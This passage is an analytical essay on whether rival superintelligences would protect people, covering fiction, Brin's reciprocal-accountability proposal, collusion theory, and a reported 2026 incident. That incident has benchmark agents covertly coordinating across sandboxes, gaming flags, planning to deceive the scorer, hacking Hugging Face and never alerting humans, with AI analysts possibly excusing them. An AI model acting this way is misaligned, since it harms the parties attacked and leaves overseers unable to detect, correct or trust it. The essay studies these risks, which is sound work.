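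The plot concerns a much smaller intervention. The New Republic, an authoritarian empire that forbids most advanced technology, has lost control of a colony to the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds. The Festival drops telephones on the planet and gives the inhabitants almost anything they ask for in exchange for stories and information. The Republic sends a fleet on a route through time that should bring it to the colony just as the Festival arrives. Martin Springfield, an engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton, tampers with the flagship so that the fleet arrives too late to change the past. The Festival then easily defeats the fleet.

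Sabotage by one engineer takes far less effort than destroying a planet, and the Eschaton prefers it when it works. The Eschaton does not oppose the Festival, which overturns the colony's society, or the Republic's secret police. It lets people suffer anything that does not endanger its past. In the sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), a totalitarian movement called the ReMastered plans to create its own god to replace the Eschaton. The Eschaton's interests match those of ordinary people more closely in this book, since the ReMastered would enslave everyone they could. It again works mainly through human agents.

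Humanity's survival in these novels is fairly secure because the Eschaton has to protect the history that produced it, which includes people. This is perhaps uncomfortable, since the Eschaton has no equally strong reason to protect humanity's future.

### Two machines of the same kind

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), created by Jonathan Nolan, sets two rival AI systems against each other in present-day New York. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, built the Machine for the American government to find people planning terrorist attacks by monitoring cameras, telephones and computers across the country. In the third season, a private company acquires a competing system, Samaritan, and persuades the government to connect it to the same sources.

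The two machines have similar abilities, but their makers treated them differently. Finch abandoned dozens of early versions of the Machine, some of which lied to him or tried to kill him. He taught the final version that each person matters, limited what it could tell its users, and had it erase its memories every night so that it could not become too powerful. Samaritan has no such restrictions. It wants an orderly society and kills people who might disturb it.

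The Machine finds a way to stop Samaritan early. It directs Finch and his colleagues to a congressman whose support will bring Samaritan into operation, and they realise it is asking them to kill him. They refuse, and Samaritan comes online soon afterwards. The series treats this as a dilemma, because killing a man for his vote is the sort of thing Samaritan would do, but sparing him leads to thousands of people dying or losing their freedom.

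The rivals also try talking. In the fourth season, Samaritan prevents all crime in New York for a day, then lets disorder return, to show what it can offer. A woman named Root speaks for the Machine, and a small boy speaks for Samaritan. The talks fail because Samaritan believes that people need a ruler and that there is room for only one. It then hunts the Machine until almost nothing remains except a compressed copy in a briefcase.

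Finch's precautions have made the Machine weaker than Samaritan. When he lets copies of the two fight on isolated computers, the Machine loses every time. This is close to Vinge's argument that rules put a machine at a disadvantage against rivals without them. Finch eventually removes some of the restrictions, and in the final episodes he releases a virus that will destroy both systems and much of the world's computing. Samaritan sends a copy of itself to a satellite, and the Machine sends its own copy after it. John Reese, one of Finch's colleagues, stays on a rooftop to complete the Machine's transmission, and a missile kills him.

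The Machine's copy wins this last fight, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier simulations. The writers needed a victory but give little reason for it. For most of the series, the two machines restrain each other and neither wins. Samaritan has to act carefully while the Machine exists, which leaves people some freedom, but many of them die in a war they do not know about.

### Colossus and Guardian

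Rival superintelligences that could fight each other may decide not to. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin builds a computer to control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. The government wants a defence that no frightened or angry person can misuse, so it seals Colossus inside a mountain and gives up any means of switching it off. Soon after it is activated, Colossus reports that another machine exists. This is Guardian, a similar computer built by the Soviet Union.

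The superpowers' computers ask for a communications link, rather than holding each other in check as the superpowers do. They begin with simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics that no human knows, and develop a language that their makers cannot read. The governments become alarmed and cut the connection. The machines demand it back, and when the governments refuse, each machine launches a missile at the other's country.

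In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the governments restore the link while the missiles are in flight. Colossus shoots down the one heading for Texas, but the other destroys its target in the Soviet Union. The machines then act as one, soon under the name Colossus. They order the death of Guardian's chief scientist, keep Forbin under constant observation, and make the armies aim their missiles at countries the machines do not yet control. When technicians secretly try to disable the warheads, Colossus waits until it can make an example of them, then detonates warheads in their silos. It promises the world an end to war, hunger and disease, and tells Forbin that people will come to love it.

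Each machine was built to prevent an attack on its own country. The two can join and still serve that purpose, because a single system in charge of all the missiles prevents attacks more reliably than two hostile ones. Both machines also have an interest in keeping anyone from disconnecting them, which their governments don't share. The governments had assumed that a Soviet machine would keep serving the Soviet Union.

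The film follows the main plot of the book but changes its setting. Jones's United States of North America becomes the present-day United States, and the Soviet scientist Kupri becomes Kuprin. The two scientists meet in London in the book and in Rome in the film. Colossus demands an entire island for a new, larger machine and orders the inhabitants to leave. The island is the Isle of Wight in the book and Crete in the film. In both versions the machines' alliance is the turning point, and no human plan succeeds afterwards.

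In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), rebels finally disable Colossus by following instructions radioed from Mars. Like the Straumers, they accept technical advice from strangers without asking what the strangers want. Colossus warns them too late that it had been preparing to defend the Earth. The Martians want much of Earth's oxygen, and in the third book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), people have to revive part of Colossus to oppose them.

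### The bargain in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. An American company and a Chinese one race to build ever more capable AI systems. In the darker of the story's two alternative endings, both countries end up with superintelligent systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

The governments prepare for war, and each relies on its system for advice. The systems instead propose a treaty under which they will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both and keep the peace, and factories will make chips that can run nothing else. The public celebrates as the old hardware disappears. The governments don't know that the new AI's goals are a compromise between those of the two systems, weighted by how much power each had, with no weight given to human interests. Consensus-1 keeps people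 comfortable for a while, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030 because they take up space it can use.

Colossus and Guardian had much the same goals, but the systems in *AI 2027* can reach an agreement without that similarity. A war would destroy factories and computers that both could use, and either system might lose, while the treaty guarantees each a share. Such an agreement requires only that both sides expect more from it than from fighting, and that each can trust the other to keep it. The chips make that trust possible because neither system can return to its old goals once the chips are in place.

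In the other ending, the American system serves the people who control it. The Chinese system still has its own goals, and it again makes a deal with the American system, this time by selling out the Chinese government. It later helps protesters overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup. A bargain between AI systems is therefore not always fatal to people in this scenario. The two endings differ in whether at least one of the AI systems represents any humans.

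### The cases compared

The machines fight when one of them cannot or will not compromise. The Eschaton cannot compromise with anyone who would erase its past, and Samaritan insists on ruling alone. The machines make deals when both can get most of what they want. People are in danger if they are on the losing side of a fight or left out of a deal.

| Story | Who restrains whom, and why | How | Cost to people |
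|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Unknown beings beyond the Powers destroy the Blight; their motive is unknown | Countermeasure extends the Slow Zone | Trillions of deaths |
| The Culture novels | Minds destroy swarms, out of concern for others and for their own safety | Constant patrols and early action | Little, but people depend entirely on the Minds |
| *Singularity Sky* | The Eschaton stops anyone who could change its past, to preserve itself | Human agents, or destruction of the offenders' worlds | Small if sabotage works; otherwise whole populations |
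| *Person of Interest* | The Machine fights Samaritan to protect individuals | Secrecy, human helpers, a virus and a final duel | Many deaths and widespread damage to computers |
| *Colossus* | Nobody at first; Colossus and Guardian join forces to prevent war and stay in control | A shared link and the threat of nuclear attack | Executions, nuclear explosions and the loss of self-government |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Nobody; the American and Chinese systems avoid a war that either might lose | A joint successor with a compromise between their goals | Almost everyone dies |

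## Would rival superintelligences protect people in reality?

Rivalry between machines usually arises by accident in these stories, and any benefit to people is luck. David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction novelist, thinks people should create it on purpose. In his WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he proposes that AI systems have separate identities and earn rewards for exposing one another's misdeeds. He calls this principle *reciprocal accountability* and claims that nothing else has ever curbed the powerful.

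### Brin's proposal

According to Brin, people who discuss AI nearly always imagine one of three situations. In the first, a few companies and governments own the AIs, which obey them. In the second, AIs copy themselves without limit and spread into every computer they can reach, like the creature in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, AIs merge into a single ruler like Skynet. Brin compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and says he has written fiction about all three.

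He thinks they all end badly because nobody can hold the AI to account. Owners can use an obedient AI to escape accountability themselves. Punishing one copy of a program presumably achieves little if a million others remain, and a single ruler has no equals to restrain it.

Brin's alternative comes from human history. Markets, courts, science, democracy and sport set able people against each other under rules that limit cheating. His favourite example, which he repeats in Brin, Hanson and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, is that a client who cannot follow a clever lawyer's argument hires another clever lawyer to attack it. Similarly, people who can no longer follow what an AI is doing could rely on other AIs that can.

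A program can copy itself or use a false name far more easily than a lawyer can, so Brin wants every powerful AI to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to verify its identity and refuse to do business with it if the check failed. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it. An AI that lost its kernel, for instance after a court case, would have to find another trusted host or live as an outlaw. Brin prefers hardware to purely mathematical identification because a superhuman AI might find a flaw in the mathematics.

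AIs that exposed a wrongdoer would receive more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list every offence in advance, and the watchers would grow more capable along with the AIs they watched. This is an advantage over a government inspector, whose abilities stay much the same while the AIs improve.

In his blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added the condition that AIs that grow and behave well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which keeps the competitors roughly equal. He called this part tricky. By 2026 he regarded it as essential, writing in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (Brin, 2026) that reciprocal accountability can only work if people copy nature's methods of individuation and selective reproduction. He also complained that the chatbot had missed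 his main subject, how to make AIs restrain each other after companies and governments have lost control of them.

### It takes only one informer

The best argument for Brin's plan is that a single informer can expose a conspiracy. If each of twenty AIs independently has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. With a hundred AIs, it is over 99%. The plan therefore doesn't require every AI to be honest or to care about people.

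The calculation depends heavily on the AIs deciding independently. If the hundred AIs are copies of one program, they will tend to make the same decision, and the chance that any of them talks may be little better than one in twenty. This is why Brin's insistence on separate individuals matters. But separate names and computers do not make AIs think differently. They would probably also need different makers, training and goals.

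Someone must also decide which accusations are true. If an AI can earn computing power by denouncing a rival, it has a reason to invent offences, and people who cannot follow the rivals' work may be unable to judge its claims. Brin declines to design a system for judging accusations, saying that he knows his limits. His plan would work best where an accuser can point to something people can check, such as a stolen password or a hidden copy of a program. It would work much less well for a dispute over whether a new drug will have a subtle effect in thirty years.

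### Why not make a deal?

An AI that catches another stealing computing power can either report the theft for a reward or demand a share. People can make reporting more attractive by raising the reward, but they cannot offer more than they have. Two AIs that expect to take over the world can offer each other half of it. Even if the plot might fail, that could be worth more to them than any reward their owners would offer.

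Human conspirators face a similar temptation and often betray each other because none of them can enforce the agreement. Superintelligences might solve this problem. In *AI 2027* they use special chips, and in Jones's *Colossus* the two machines find that they have much the same goals. The 2014 paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another possibility. Its six authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

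Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if each will do so only when it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the apparent circularity. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. Their code guarantees that they will cooperate if they find a proof of this statement, so the theorem implies that a proof exists, and they find it and cooperate. A program that was going to cheat would get nothing, because the other program could not prove that it would cooperate and so would not cooperate with it.

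In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky concludes that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate. A group of sufficiently intelligent agents could then behave like a single agent.

The proof concerns very simple programs, though, whereas a modern AI is a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up its intentions in them. Each conspirator would also need to know that the code it had read was the code the other was running. Brin's own scheme might help with that, because conspiring AIs could verify each other using the same reliable method that customers use to verify an AI's identity.

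Brin finds the fear of collusion unimaginative. In a reply that one of his blog's readers quotes, he asks why people assume AIs would conspire to form a Skynet, and suggests it is because those people would do so themselves. In WIRED he hopes that very intelligent AIs will see that a competitive system is in their own interest, since it produced the civilisation that made them. When a reader passed on a chatbot's similar worry about AIs that resist monitoring, Brin answered that human criminals and oligarchs do the same. These replies show that collusion isn't inevitable, but they don't give an AI a reason to turn down a good offer to collude.

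### A balance that leaves people out

Even if the rival AIs never collude and none of them wins, people might still lose, because each AI would be protecting itself from the others, not protecting us. Brin relies on history, which also has examples of this. In the 1880s the European powers held each other accountable and kept any one of them from dominating the continent, but this did very little good for the people they colonised. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without any Africans taking part.

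In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a future with many competing superintelligent agents *multipolar*. He worries more about economics than conspiracy. If machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, wages may fall below what people need, and only those who own assets will be comfortable. He compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, without any conspiracy and despite fierce competition among car makers.

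Another objection is that the rivals may not care about people. Caplan (2016), an economist, quotes a list of claims that Yudkowsky had sent him, asking where he disagreed. One is that the paperclip machine need not hate people to harm them. Caplan agreed with another, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the claims grouped with that one too full of jargon to judge. Adding a second machine that wants staples doesn't protect people, because both machines would still use them as raw material.

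Brin had defended reciprocal accountability on his blog well before the WIRED essay, and critics raised this point then. The Foresight Institute post *Mind Children* quotes a reply by the writer Michael Anissimov, who thought it anthropomorphic to expect AIs to care about an invitation to join our civilisation. He argued that humans evolved to respond to such invitations over millions of years of social life, and that an AI will not have this trait unless somebody puts it there. The post accepts this but says it may not matter much, because belonging to a civilisation has such large advantages that joining will be the AIs' only rational choice.

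That is probably true of an AI only slightly more capable than people, which would need our factories, laws and customers. It is less convincing once AIs are far more capable, because a thousand superintelligences could have a thriving civilisation of their own, with trade, courts and a division of labour, and get all those advantages without including us. Brin's sanction of refusing to do business also works only as long as the AIs want human business.

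Brin wants humans to keep helping to shape the AIs' idea of bad behaviour, and he thinks that individual AIs, unlike a swarm of copies, could become citizens and vote. Human institutions suggest that such arrangements can outlast the balance of power that created them. Rich countries do not usually abolish the pensions of old people who can no longer work or fight. But pensioners vote, have children who love them, and belong to the same species as the people who pay, and an AI would need some comparable reason to keep protecting humans.

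The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the same collection as Brin, thinks people should worry less about being displaced. He regards future AIs as descendants, and points out that humans have long accepted that their descendants will have different values, grow more powerful and win conflicts with them. This position is coherent, but Hanson is explaining why we might not mind losing to AIs, which doesn't settle whether rival AIs would protect us.

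### War, and a winner

Brin pictures his great minds arguing "politely, and under civil rules". A participant in *Friendlier AI through politics*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that this assumes much of what Brin needs to prove. To make AIs that will not use force on each other, even when force would work, people would have to give them a value and make sure they keep it. If people could do that, they could perhaps give the AIs the value of not harming people, and would need the rivalry much less.

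Another participant imagined AIs that each sincerely want to protect people but disagree about what that means. One that believes in women's liberation might regard one that enforces Islamic law as a danger to half of humanity, and try to destroy it. The participant admits that imperfect people manage to live together, so perhaps AIs could too. But people have often kept the peace because war would have done them too much harm, and an AI with backup copies on several continents might lose much less in a war than the people who live near its targets. Bystanders die in large numbers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* when one side uses Countermeasure, and *Person of Interest* depicts a smaller version of the same problem.

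Rivalry also has to last if it is to protect people. Brin calls for competitors of roughly equal strength, but equality is hard to maintain among minds that improve themselves. If two AIs double in ability every month and one starts three months earlier, it will always be eight times as able as the other. If more capable AIs also improve faster, that ratio will grow.

Rivalry between superintelligences could end in what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single agency that makes the decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its position. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, an essay that rejects the idea, explains that it rests on two assumptions, that AI may be able to improve itself very quickly and that better technology tends to concentrate power. Several AIs that had made a binding agreement would also count as a singleton, so people could end up in much the same position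 whether the AIs colluded successfully or one of them defeated the rest.

Brin proposes making a successful AI divide before it gets too far ahead. This could work early on, while the other AIs combined are still stronger than the leader and can refuse it resources. Once it is stronger than all of them combined, somebody has to persuade it to split. Brin expects some AI to try to become Skynet, because "cheating is a law of nature", but says there comes a point when you must trust your children. The plan then depends on the AIs' goodwill, which reciprocal accountability was supposed to make unnecessary.

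Palladium's essay expects rivalry to continue for a different reason, that no mind or government can stay united for long. A superintelligence that ruled the world would need specialised parts, as a state needs an army and a treasury. The parts would compete for resources, and with no outside enemy to fear, they would have little reason to stay loyal. The essay adds that theorems such as Gödel's and Löb's seem to rule out a mind that can fully predict itself. This goes too far, since a mind can be quite stable without being able to prove everything about itself, and the cooperating programs described above depend on Löb's theorem.

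Even if the essay is right, its conclusion offers little hope that rivalry will protect people. It predicts endless struggle under the law of the jungle, in a future that may be "incompatible with natural humanity". Brin needs competition to continue under rules that favour people, but the essay argues that struggle destroys any value that does not help the competitors survive.

### The Hugging Face incident

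In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had an opportunity to report one another to humans. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments, and were not supposed to be able to contact each other.

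*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The investigators were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that the agents all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Other agents replied the same way, and the agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

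Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without doing the exercise. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them for this, so they spent most of the following days looking for ways to deceive it. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues to how the scoring system worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of their runs ended at once, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

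#### Nobody told the humans

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues searched roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, for signs that an agent had considered alerting a human. They found three to six real cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone. One reasoned that reporting some exposed passwords was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

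If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1% chance of reporting the others, independently of the rest, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1% or their decisions were not independent, and both are likely. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Besides keeping quiet, the agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing in order to gather information for the others. One agent agreed to end its run early for an experiment, with a large part of its budget left, after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agent trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

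This counts against the expectation that separate AIs will become rivals by default, but it isn't a fair test of Brin's plan. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for informing, and they had no obvious way to do it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model facing the same obstacle, so they were closer to Brin's spreading mass than to his society of individuals. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain much of their behaviour without any loyalty to other AIs.

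#### Accountable to each other

The agents also invented some of the institutions Brin recommends. They adopted names and developed conventions for claiming work, calling for a pause or vetoing a plan. One agent asked the group for consent to email a researcher from a hacked account and request data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. After a case of accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for checking their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

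The agents sometimes held each other to account, and once this protected an outsider. But their rules mostly made the attack run more smoothly. One agent used its signature scheme only for high-stakes instructions to the group, so that others would know whom to trust. Some agents with misgivings took them to the message board, as if it were a proper authority, rather than to a human. Brin's identities and mutual criticism can serve whatever purpose the group already has, so whether they protect people depends almost entirely on the rewards that are supposed to connect them to human interests.

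#### AIs as investigators

The investigation was itself a small trial of using AIs to watch other AIs. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), far more than they could read. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They say the investigation would otherwise have been infeasible in the time. This supports Brin's claim that people will need AIs to catch AIs.

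It also shows that an AI analyst can adopt the point of view of the agent it is investigating. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, often did this when reading agents' transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have been too harsh, since the agent had the message board's approval.

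Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analyst was covering for the agent, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or misled them elsewhere. Brin sees it as a strength that the watchers "are made of the same stuff as the watched". This similarity helps them understand what they see, but it may also lead them to excuse it.

#### From agents to superintelligences

None of these agents was a superintelligence. They misunderstood how they were being scored, sometimes got in each other's way, and made confident predictions that proved false. A more capable group might collude far better, but more capable watchers might also be better at catching it, and we can't tell from this incident which effect would be larger. Still, these agents plotted together with only a shared problem and a place to leave messages, so a plot among AIs requires neither superhuman intelligence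 nor a secret treaty.

An experiment closer to Brin's proposal would use models from several companies, give each one a working way to report the others, and reward accurate reports while penalising false ones. It would also let the wrongdoer offer a bribe. It would be encouraging if the models still informed on each other when the bribe was larger than the reward, and researchers could repeat the test as models improved. The result would still be weak evidence about superintelligences, because a sufficiently clever AI might recognise the test and inform on its partner to win people's trust.

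## How do readers and commentators use these stories to discuss AI risk?

People soon nicknamed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "Skynet Day", a reference to a film. Kellman and Bahr (2026) covered it for the Associated Press in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, and a Detroit television station filed their story under entertainment.

The name Skynet saves a lot of explaining, because most people know it as a computer system that turns on its makers. But it also suggests a single mind that fights to survive and wants to kill everyone. The headline mentioned "a rogue agent". A reader who pictures Skynet will look for one hostile machine, and may overlook that hundreds of agents cooperated and none of them told a human.

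People who argue about AI use stories to name a danger, illustrate an argument, move an audience, or work through a scenario by following a chain of imagined events. One text often does several of these at once. These uses require different things from a story. It only has to be recognisable to name a danger, but it is of little use as a scenario if its events don't follow from one another.

### Reading Vinge in 2026

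In 2026, a LessWrong user who had just reread Vinge's Zones of Thought novels was struck by how much Vinge had written about a world full of language models without ever having seen one. The user posted an essay illustrating this with examples from all three books.

In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a managed infection makes some specialists "Focused". They can work without distraction but lose most of what makes them human, and their masters use them for analysis, translation and programming. The poster thinks they resemble language models even in their faults, such as making things up and finding ways to score well without doing the task. The comparison is clever, but it applies only to the work the Focused produce, because they are enslaved people and their slavery is much of what the novel is about.

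The example from *The Children of the Sky* is closer to ordinary life. The refugee children grew up with machines that did much of their thinking, and are now stuck in the Slow Zone with a ship's computer that the poster rates at about the level of 2022. They think writing a program by hand is work for small children and idiots. When one of them falls ill, they are surprised that they can't get a cure by asking for it. The poster, who uses AI at work and for thinking, sympathises with them after noticing some of his or her own abilities fading. According to the post, the children rebel mostly because they want their machines back. They also have a political reason that the post leaves out, which is that they doubt the official story of Countermeasure.

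#### The warning about the Blight

The poster then turns to the Blight and describes the researchers at the High Lab much as critics describe AI companies. The researchers found something in an abandoned archive, thought it looked safe and started it up, believing they could keep it isolated, learn from it and shut it off if necessary.

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Straumer researchers did not know the Blight was in the archive, and it was running before they recognised what they had built. This arguably strengthens the comparison with AI companies, because nobody at those companies plans to build a Blight either, and a company that improves its product in small steps might not notice which step was dangerous. But the archive contained a design for a mind that already had its own purpose, whereas AI companies train new minds and have some influence over their goals, which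 the Straumers did not have.

The poster also blames the Blight for trillions of deaths that Countermeasure causes in the novel. The Straumers and the Blight are still responsible in a looser sense, since nobody would have needed Countermeasure without them. But the correction changes the moral. The poster warns about what a superintelligence might do to people, but Vinge also shows that people can depend on machines so heavily that stopping a dangerous one kills them. That point would have suited the poster's essay, because its pages on the refugee children are about the same kind of dependence.

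The poster also mistakenly claims that superintelligences in the Transcend helped stop the Blight because they cared about the people below. Little in the novel supports this, since the only rescuers who clearly care are the two programs copied from humans.

The poster concludes that if we create a Blight, we have little reason to think we will be as lucky as Vinge's characters. That conclusion doesn't depend on the rescuers' motives, because we know of no older superintelligence that could help us. If there is one, the novel offers no reason to expect it to be gentle.

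#### Are Vinge's machines like language models?

One reader replied that they had read the novel long ago and remembered its AIs as more "agentic" than language models, meaning that the AIs pursued their own aims over time. The poster agreed that they sometimes did, but pointed out that people now build agents out of language models. The poster added that the likeness is mostly in the Slow Zone, and that the Powers are too inscrutable to compare with anything.

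If the resemblance is confined to the Slow Zone, as this answer implies, it covers the Focused and the ship's computer but not the Blight. The warning about the Blight then depends on the overconfidence of the people who released it, which could lead people to release many kinds of machine. Vinge's apparent foresight about today's chatbots doesn't strengthen the warning, though readers impressed by that foresight may find the warning more convincing.

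### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Vinge, and researchers who worry about AI have often regretted the film's popularity. In a 2018 interview, the podcaster Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious robots a "cartoon fear" that nobody serious held. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

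Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, expressed the same view in March 2021, when her colleague Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked her whether it was for real. She thought the films had damaged work on AI risk because people hear that robots will develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come after us with guns, find this ridiculous, and dismiss the rest. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

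The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) argues in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that AI risk resembles the Terminator films, apart from the time travel. The films and the researchers share the premises that people may build machines more powerful than themselves and that those machines may not share human goals. Yglesias (2022) took up the argument a month later in *The case for Terminator analogies*.

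#### Malice

Defenders of the *Terminator* analogy are largely right that Skynet is not malicious. As skluug points out, neither of the first two films claims that Skynet hates anyone. It attacks people because it sees them as a threat. Critics who remember a hateful machine may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an artificial agent gives a speech comparing humanity to a disease.

skluug goes on to call the plot a case of instrumental convergence, although the films never show what Skynet wants to survive for. Yglesias fills the gap by supposing that its makers had told it to eliminate threats. That is a sensible guess about a defence computer, but he supplies it himself.

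Trying to distance AI risk from the films can also lead to mistakes. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*. According to skluug, he got the plot wrong by saying that people built Skynet to slaughter people. He also misread the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described machines that seek influence. Matthews took this to mean persuading people, but Christiano later explained that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant. Matthews therefore made the real worry seem less like the film than it was. A commenter, evidently Matthews, replied under skluug's essay that he had not seen the film for a while.

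#### Robot bodies

The critics have a better case about the robots, which are on screen for most of both films. A viewer could easily conclude that we would be safe if nobody built robots. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that humanoid killer robots are unlikely because the design is so inefficient.

Yglesias accepts this and asks people to ignore the androids. For him, the relevant event is the nuclear war, which happens off screen, and nobody doubts that a computer could launch a missile. But that is a lot to ask of an audience, and one of skluug's readers complained that the films spend hours on fights that people can win for every few minutes on the problem itself. skluug concedes that the war looks like a broadly fair fight and that Skynet never does anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. A superintelligence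 would then be "worse than Terminator", which is awkward to say when trying to convince someone that the subject is serious.

#### Resistance to shutdown and the arms race

The scene in which Skynet's operators try to shut it down is probably the most useful part of the films for discussing AI. Yglesias concludes from it that people have to get a dangerous system's design right before they switch it on, because trying to disable it afterwards may start the disaster. Hogan's experiment with Spartacus has the same premise, but many more people have heard of Skynet.

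Yglesias also credits the *Terminator* series with showing why nobody can simply stop developing AI weapons. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it, but in the third film she turns out to have only delayed it. Yglesias attributes this to rivalry between the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces, none of which will give up a weapon while the others keep working on theirs.

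The films hardly show this, though it is a reasonable account of the world. When the Terminator explains that Skynet attacked Russia, the young John Connor asks why, since the Russians are "our friends now". In the third film, the American military activates Skynet to stop a computer virus, not to keep up with a foreign rival. *Colossus* is a better example of a story about an arms race between machines.

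#### Which audience?

skluug suspected that most people who reject the comparison do so because they are afraid of sounding crazy. He thought this was dishonest and also unlikely to work. If a researcher says that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder what they have misunderstood.

Some of his readers persuaded him that this was too harsh. Busy officials and engineers decide within moments whether an idea deserves their attention, and may assume that anyone who mentions the film got the worry from it. skluug replied in a second essay that voters matter too, and that large public spending on the problem would require a message they could understand. Another reader reported that the comparison had never hurt his attempts to explain the risk. He had repeated the usual complaints about the film for years, then watched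 *Terminator 2* and was embarrassed to find that Skynet was fairly close to what he worried about.

Yglesias adds that researchers who think the danger is imaginary also dislike the films, and takes this as evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. This doesn't follow, because even if the sceptics dislike the films for frightening people, as he assumes, the same films can give others an excuse to laugh off the danger.

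The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the defenders are discussing what happens in the films and the critics are discussing what a listener will picture on hearing the title. Yglesias suggests that people accept the comparison and immediately say which part they mean. This seems sensible, but it works only if the listener pays attention to the explanation.

### Politicians and company heads

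In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a congressman who argued for light regulation by saying that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots rising up". Butterick agrees that such an army is implausible, because an intelligent machine would find more efficient ways to fight, and he calls the idea the "Skynet fallacy". But ruling out the robots does not rule out those other methods.

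Steven Greenhut makes the same comparison in *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), an R Street Institute opinion piece. He wrote it after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Greenhut remarks that such news may make people steeped in dystopian films start thinking about a bunker. His headline uses the film to calm readers, whereas the Associated Press headline about "Skynet Day" used it to convey alarm.

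#### President Biden and the Entity

The best-known story about a film influencing AI policy concerns President Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said the president saw plenty more to worry about "if he hadn't already been concerned".

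Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. The article cited the same remark from Reed, but he had made a weaker claim, since he assumed Biden was already concerned.

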